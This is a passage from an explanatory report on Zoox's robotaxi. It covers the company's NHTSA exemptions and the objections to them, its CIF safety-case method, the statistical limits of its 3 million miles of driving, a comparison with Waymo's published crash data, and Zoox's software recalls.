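NHTSA closed the audit query the same day. By then the case covered 64 vehicles, and all those still on public roads had an exemption. Zoox had withdrawn certain 2023 models that lacked one. NHTSA announced no penalty in its closing summary, and it did not decide whether the 2022 certificate had been false or whether Zoox had used reasonable care. Zoox said it was glad to "put these discussions behind us", according to The American Bazaar. Another manufacturer that certified a vehicle on the basis of a standard's purpose would risk a similar investigation, and the case did not settle whether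 such a certification is valid.

### Permission to charge for rides

Zoox applied for a commercial exemption on 22 August 2025, less than three weeks after it received its first exemption. It asked for two years and up to 2,500 vehicles a year, the most the law allows. NHTSA opened the application to public comment in March 2026 with a Federal Register notice, *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026).

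In its application, Zoox could no longer argue, as it had in 2022, that the vehicle fully complied with federal standards. It had to show instead that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as a compliant one. Zoox explained how the design prevented it from certifying compliance with parts of eight standards, and gave the missing brake pedal as one reason. This did not amount to admitting that the earlier certificate was dishonest, because an applicant can accept a regulator's reading of the standards without agreeing with it.

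On 30 July 2026, NHTSA announced that it had approved Zoox's exemption from eight federal vehicle standards, effective from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. NHTSA (2026) found that complying with them would prevent Zoox from deploying a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the robotaxi's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", according to Claims Journal. He said NHTSA still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately".

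His second remark limits the first, because the FMVSS include no driving test and a comparison with compliant cars therefore mostly concerns equipment and crash protection. NHTSA dealt with the driving separately through Operational Authorizations, which it can update and widen as the software develops. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where it operates and keep all its remote operators in the United States. It may not sell the vehicles to the public, and NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems.

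Zoox still needed state and local approval before it could charge for rides. Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* reported that paid trips in Las Vegas could begin as early as 10 August.

### Objections to the exemption

The public sent in 120 comments. Supporters included cyclists, disability rights groups, road safety organisations and right-wing women's groups, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. Transport unions were among the opponents.

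In *Zoox; Temporary Exemption from Various Requirements of the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety* (2026), the union federation Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, objected first to the use of an exemption. It quoted NHTSA's guidance that an exemption is not a way to excuse a manufacturer because the rules are inconvenient or don't suit its preferred design. The same guidance suggests that the maker of a radically different vehicle may do better to petition for new rules. The federation argued that approving Zoox's application would make its terms the standard for the whole industry without the usual process for setting one.

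This is a serious objection to exemptions as a permanent system, but a weaker one to a single grant, which covers a limited number of vehicles for two years.

The unions also feared that passengers might be trapped after a crash or system failure and that hackers might interfere with the vehicle, and they thought Zoox had said too little about where and in what conditions it would drive. On the first concern, Zoox's 2021 report described backup batteries that can open the doors, and in January 2026 the company gave NHTSA an emergency response guide and training material for first responders. The unions asked NHTSA, if it approved the application, to review any change in operating conditions beforehand and to collect data on malfunctions and remote interventions. The Operational Authorizations and the reporting rules partly meet both requests.

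Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which had criticised the industry's safety self-assessments in 2018, made a similar complaint about the application. Its general counsel, Peter Kurdock, said there was "no data behind the promises" (Associated Press, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026). Zoox had submitted nine appendices and answered further questions from NHTSA, but the public could see only redacted versions, so Kurdock's group could not tell whether the evidence was weak or just redacted. The redactions are a problem for a process meant to let outsiders test a company's claims, even if NHTSA's staff saw everything.

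Reason magazine supported looser rules but worried that rules shaped around Zoox might not suit later competitors. Zoox was the only company with a commercial exemption, and NHTSA had promised oversight that could "evolve as Zoox's technology advances".

### Rules for vehicles without drivers

NHTSA is also rewriting the standards themselves. Its July announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, listed changes to seven of the eight standards in Zoox's exemption. The table shows how far each change had progressed.

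| Standard | Subject | Change, as of 30 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No. 103 | Windscreen defrosting and defogging | Proposed |
| No. 104 | Windscreen wiping and washing | Proposed |
| No. 108 | Lamps and reflectors | Planned |
| No. 111 | Rear visibility | Planned |
| No. 135 | Brakes | Proposed |
| No. 201 | Protection from impacts with the interior | Planned, for sun visors and warning labels |
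| No. 205 | Window glass and other glazing | Not listed |
| No. 208 | Crash protection | Planned, for sun visors and warning labels |

The agency said individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once these changes are complete. It is also putting $5 million into a three-year project to help develop the first federal performance standards for automated driving. Morrison expects the standards before the end of the Trump administration, and NHTSA told Reason that developers would certify their own compliance with them. Zoox certified a robotaxi without a brake pedal in 2022, and could then do so again under a rule that no longer required one.

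## What safety measures did Rosekind want published, and has Zoox published them?

There is no federal driving test for robotaxis, so the public depends largely on what companies choose to publish about their safety. Rosekind called for openness about safety throughout his time at Zoox, but in his main interviews he never said which figures a company should publish about its driving. In August 2026, four years after he left, Zoox published its method for deciding whether its robotaxis are safe enough to operate, but not the target they have to meet or how close they come to it.

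### Rosekind's case for openness

Rosekind warned in 2018 that a company might tick a box without making anyone safer. The examples in *Zoox's Maddening Struggle to Make Robo-Cars Safe* included a car that had driven 50 million miles and one that reliably pulled over for the police. Mileage is evidence of safety only when the company also gives the number of crashes and a fair comparison with human drivers.

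Rosekind was due to speak at the World Safety Summit on Autonomous Technology in 2019. Before the event, he said in Velodyne Lidar's *An Interview with Mark Rosekind, Chief Safety Innovation Officer at Zoox* that developers could learn "robust safety data-sharing" from aviation, healthcare and industry. He called transparency critical for public trust but did not mention a metric.

Earlier that year he had helped launch Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), which later disputed the IIHS study of preventable crashes. He said PAVE's purpose was to inform the public, policymakers and the media about automated vehicles. He did not suggest that it would also release crash data.

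Rosekind made a more definite promise in 2021, when he told Hawkins, a reporter for The Verge, that crash data would come soon. Zoox does not appear to have kept that promise before Rosekind left.

Rosekind gave his fullest account to Siemens in 2022. He said trust requires data showing the vehicle is safe, transparency about how the company made it safe, and experience of riding in it. He thought the main obstacle at the time was lack of experience, because few people could get a ride. Passengers in Zoox's converted Toyotas had told the company the trip was boring, which he took as a good sign.

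Riding in a robotaxi is poor evidence of its safety, though it may well build trust. Almost every ride would be uneventful even in a vehicle that crashed ten times as often as human drivers do. Detecting a difference like that requires data from a whole fleet.

Rosekind's comparison with airlines also only partly supports his case for publishing safety data. He argued that airlines do not compete on safety, and that nobody boards a plane looking for a star rating next to the cockpit. But airlines can learn from one another's mistakes without publishing anything, whereas public trust, by his own account, requires companies to show their data to the public too.

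Rosekind told Siemens that worries about intellectual property sometimes keep companies from talking to each other, and that the government could bring them into one room with a safety objective to meet. The first topic he would raise there was "How safe is safe enough?"

### Did he ever name a target?

In 2016, while he still ran NHTSA, Rosekind reportedly said that automated cars should be at least twice as safe as human drivers. That standard does not specify which outcomes to count. For example, a fleet could have half as many deaths per mile as human drivers but just as many minor collisions. The figure does not appear in his WIRED, Velodyne or Siemens interviews.

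At Zoox, Rosekind named a measure for crash protection, the five-star rating he wanted for every seat. He also supported the Department of Transportation's long-term goal of zero road deaths. The closest thing to a measure for driving was an idea popular at Zoox in 2018, a test based on the 94 percent of crashes attributed to human error.

Rosekind went no further because, as he told Siemens, nobody in a hundred years had worked out how safe is safe enough for human drivers, even with about 100 people dying on US roads every day. He thought it "kind of naive" to assume that the industry already had the right metrics, methods or data for a new technology.

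As Rosekind said, no one had agreed on an acceptable number of deaths, but a company can publish its crash rate next to the government's estimate of the human rate without that agreement. Readers could then decide whether the difference was large enough.

### How Zoox estimates risk

Zoox eventually based its own target on a comparison of this kind. Its method, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework*, centres on a metric called CIF, for collision, injury and fatality. Zoox estimates how many miles its vehicles would drive, on average, per collision, per injury and per death. It counts harm to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and includes injuries at every level of a standard medical scale.

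The estimate combines risks from the driving software, the vehicle's hardware and the company's operations. The operational risks include mistakes by the remote staff who send guidance to a vehicle when it requests help, and faults in the tools they use.

Zoox assesses its driving software mostly in simulation. Its programs search invented scenarios for the conditions most likely to end in a collision, then test variations on them. Zoox weights the results by how often its real fleet meets such conditions. As an illustration, suppose a simulated vehicle hits a swerving cyclist once in 10,000 runs, and real vehicles meet a swerving cyclist once every 500 miles. That scenario would add one collision per 5 million miles to the estimated collision rate. If the real fleet met swerving cyclists twice as often, or if real cyclists were harder to predict than simulated ones, the true risk would be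 higher than the estimate.

Zoox also replays recorded drives through its latest software, mainly choosing rare and dangerous moments. On closed tracks, it stages scenes that are hard to simulate accurately because they depend on what the sensors can see.

### The human benchmark and the release decision

Zoox compares its estimate with human drivers, using federal data on crashes, deaths and miles travelled. It adjusts the data for the speeds of the roads in its operational design domain. For example, if people crash once per 200,000 miles on 25 mph streets and once per 500,000 miles on 45 mph roads, a fleet that does 80 percent of its driving on the slower streets should be compared with a human rate of about one crash per 227,000 miles. If the fleet split its driving equally between the two, the human rate would be about one per 286,000 miles. The same robotaxi could therefore look better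 or worse than a human driver depending on which mix Zoox used.

Before any safety-relevant change to the software, hardware or operations, Zoox updates its safety case and checks that the combined CIF estimate meets its targets. It also requires the vehicle to do at least as well as ordinary human drivers in a set of emergencies, because these are too rare to affect CIF much. The last step before Zoox approves new software for driverless use is to drive it on public roads in converted test cars, with people monitoring it.

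This is far more than Zoox disclosed in its 2018 and 2021 reports, and an engineer could argue with much of it. But the company describes its target only as "significantly safer" than human drivers. As The Next Web pointed out, Zoox doesn't say how much safer that is or what figure its fleet currently reaches. It also gives no margin of error for its estimates. An outsider can therefore judge whether the method is sensible, but not whether a particular release passed, or by how much.

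The framework is not an independent certification either. It reflects Zoox's own methods and assumptions, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, but it gives regulators and academics something concrete to examine.

### What can 3 million miles prove?

Zoox relies on simulation partly because its robotaxi has no controls for a safety driver. Waymo drove millions of supervised miles before removing the driver, but Zoox could not do that in its own vehicle. Qi Hommes, the Zoox vice president in charge of system design, told Axios that the company had to take a more analytical approach "rather than just driving a lot of miles". She said Zoox had started with a small fleet, compared its real performance with the predictions, and now, with 3 million miles of driving, had "quite a high confidence in our analytical prediction".

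Three million miles is far too few to check the prediction for deaths. If a robotaxi fleet had the same number of deaths per mile as human drivers, r, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be about e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3, so a fleet needs to drive about 3/r miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers.

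At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the requirement is 250 million miles. The actual rate has fallen, so the requirement is now higher. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which gives 273 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which gives 294 million.

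Zoox has driven about 3 million miles, or about 1 percent of that distance. A fleet as dangerous as the average human driver would have a 97 percent chance of driving that far without killing anyone. Zoox would need about 588 million miles without a death to show that it was twice as safe as human drivers, which was the standard from 2016. One death would raise the basic requirement from 294 million miles to around 465 million.

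These figures use the national average, which includes motorways and country roads, so the number for Zoox's city streets would be somewhat different, though still very large. Using simulation is reasonable, because no company could wait for that much evidence before its first driverless ride. But the estimate of deaths then depends on how realistic the simulations are, and 3 million miles is enough to test that directly only for more common events, such as minor collisions.

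A safe record in Zoox's test cars, which are converted Toyotas, is only partial evidence that its robotaxi is safe. The test cars run Zoox's software, but the robotaxi has different brakes, steering and seating.

### Waymo publishes its results

Waymo's fleet has driven much farther, reaching 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the company. Waymo publishes its crash rates next to estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The table gives crashes per million miles across all five areas Waymo lists.

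| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo adds 95 percent confidence intervals and breaks the results down by city and type of crash. It also lets researchers download the NHTSA report number of each crash it counted, so they can look up the original reports and repeat the calculation. Zoox has published nothing comparable.

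Waymo still chose its own comparison, and it acknowledges that no perfect one exists. Robotaxi companies have to report very minor crashes, while human drivers often don't report theirs to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this, using NHTSA's estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. It makes no such correction for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, which probably makes human drivers look a little safer than they are. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its vehicles drive most, whereas Zoox's published method mentions only road speeds and the mix of roads.

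The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has since had trouble. In November 2026 the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California had banned them from its freeways days earlier (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Waymo's good record on city streets is strong evidence of how safely its vehicles drive there, but much weaker evidence of how safely they drive elsewhere.

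Zoox has driven fewer miles than Waymo, but it could already publish a useful injury figure. At the rate in Waymo's table, human drivers would be expected to have about 11 injury crashes in 3 million miles. Five or fewer for Zoox over that distance would be fairly good evidence that its vehicles injure people less often than human drivers do. Zoox would need a benchmark for its own roads, since Waymo's figures do not cover Las Vegas, but its framework already describes how to build one.

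### What outsiders can check

Some information about Zoox's driving is public because regulators require it. NHTSA had recorded 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode as of March 2026, according to The Next Web. The number means little on its own because it includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, and many may have been trivial. For example, 41 percent of the Waymo crashes that did not involve a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

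Calculating a crash rate also requires the mileage of the same vehicles over the same period. Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks company filings in California, lists 13,386 Zoox trips and roughly 76,000 vehicle miles in the state for June 2026. Some entries are missing or redacted, and the filings do not cover Las Vegas. The monthly mileage reports that Zoox sends NHTSA would supply the missing mileage, but the published terms do not require Zoox to release them.

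Recall reports are more informative because a manufacturer has to explain what went wrong. After Rosekind left, Zoox filed five between March 2025 and July 2026, all for driving software.

| Filed | Fault | What happened | Vehicles covered | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Braked too hard, for a nearby cyclist or a collision that was not coming | Motorcycles hit two test cars from behind | 258 | Software updates in July and November 2024 |
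| 1 May 2025 | Above 40 mph, wrongly predicted that a car edging out of a driveway would keep going | A robotaxi and a car collided in Las Vegas, with no injuries | 270 test cars and robotaxis | Software update in April 2025 |
| 22 May 2025 | Could lose track of a person lying beside a stopped or very slow vehicle | An e-scooter rider hit a stopped robotaxi in San Francisco and fell, with minor injuries | 270 test cars and robotaxis | Software update in May 2025 |
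| December 2025 | Crossed lane lines unnecessarily near junctions | 62 cases, with no collisions | 332 test cars and robotaxis | Software updates in November and December 2025 |
| July 2026 | Could fail to detect heavy smoke | An empty robotaxi drove into a fire scene, with no injuries | 105 robotaxis | Software update in July 2026 |

The count for March comes from *Zoox, Inc. Recalls Reported in 2025*. Zoox did not say how many of the vehicles in the next three recalls were test cars and how many were robotaxis.

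The March recall is the clearest case of an outside check making a difference, because without NHTSA's investigation the public might never have had an official account of the braking problem. Both crashes happened in April 2024, in test cars with safety drivers, and NHTSA opened its investigation that May. Zoox argued that the braking was not a defect, because such situations were rare and the harm was minor, and said it had never happened in a robotaxi. Zoox had already updated the software, but it filed the recall only "in light of NHTSA's position".

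Two days after the Las Vegas crash, Zoox used simulation to confirm that the error occurred only above 40 mph, according to its report to NHTSA. But the affected software had been on public roads since August 2024, so the company's earlier tests had not stopped its release.

In San Francisco, the robotaxi began to move after the scooter rider fell beside it, but it did not touch the rider. Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles until it had installed a fix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). The lane-crossing problem took longer to fix. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), Zoox began investigating after a robotaxi made a wide turn in August 2025, and its first update solved only part of the problem. The complete fix came in December.

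The smoke recall shows what CIF can miss. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty robotaxi drove into a fire scene that had not been marked off with cones in June 2026, braked hard and stopped, then reversed out with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox found no other case like it. The vehicle hit nobody, so the incident would not count as a collision, injury or death, even though a robotaxi in the way of firefighters is dangerous. Zoox says it tracks near misses and operational safety separately, but it has not published those results either.

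Waymo's recall of 4,488 vehicles and Zoox's recall of 105 mainly reflect the size of their fleets, so the numbers don't measure danger. A company that investigates its own mistakes thoroughly may also file more recalls than one that doesn't.
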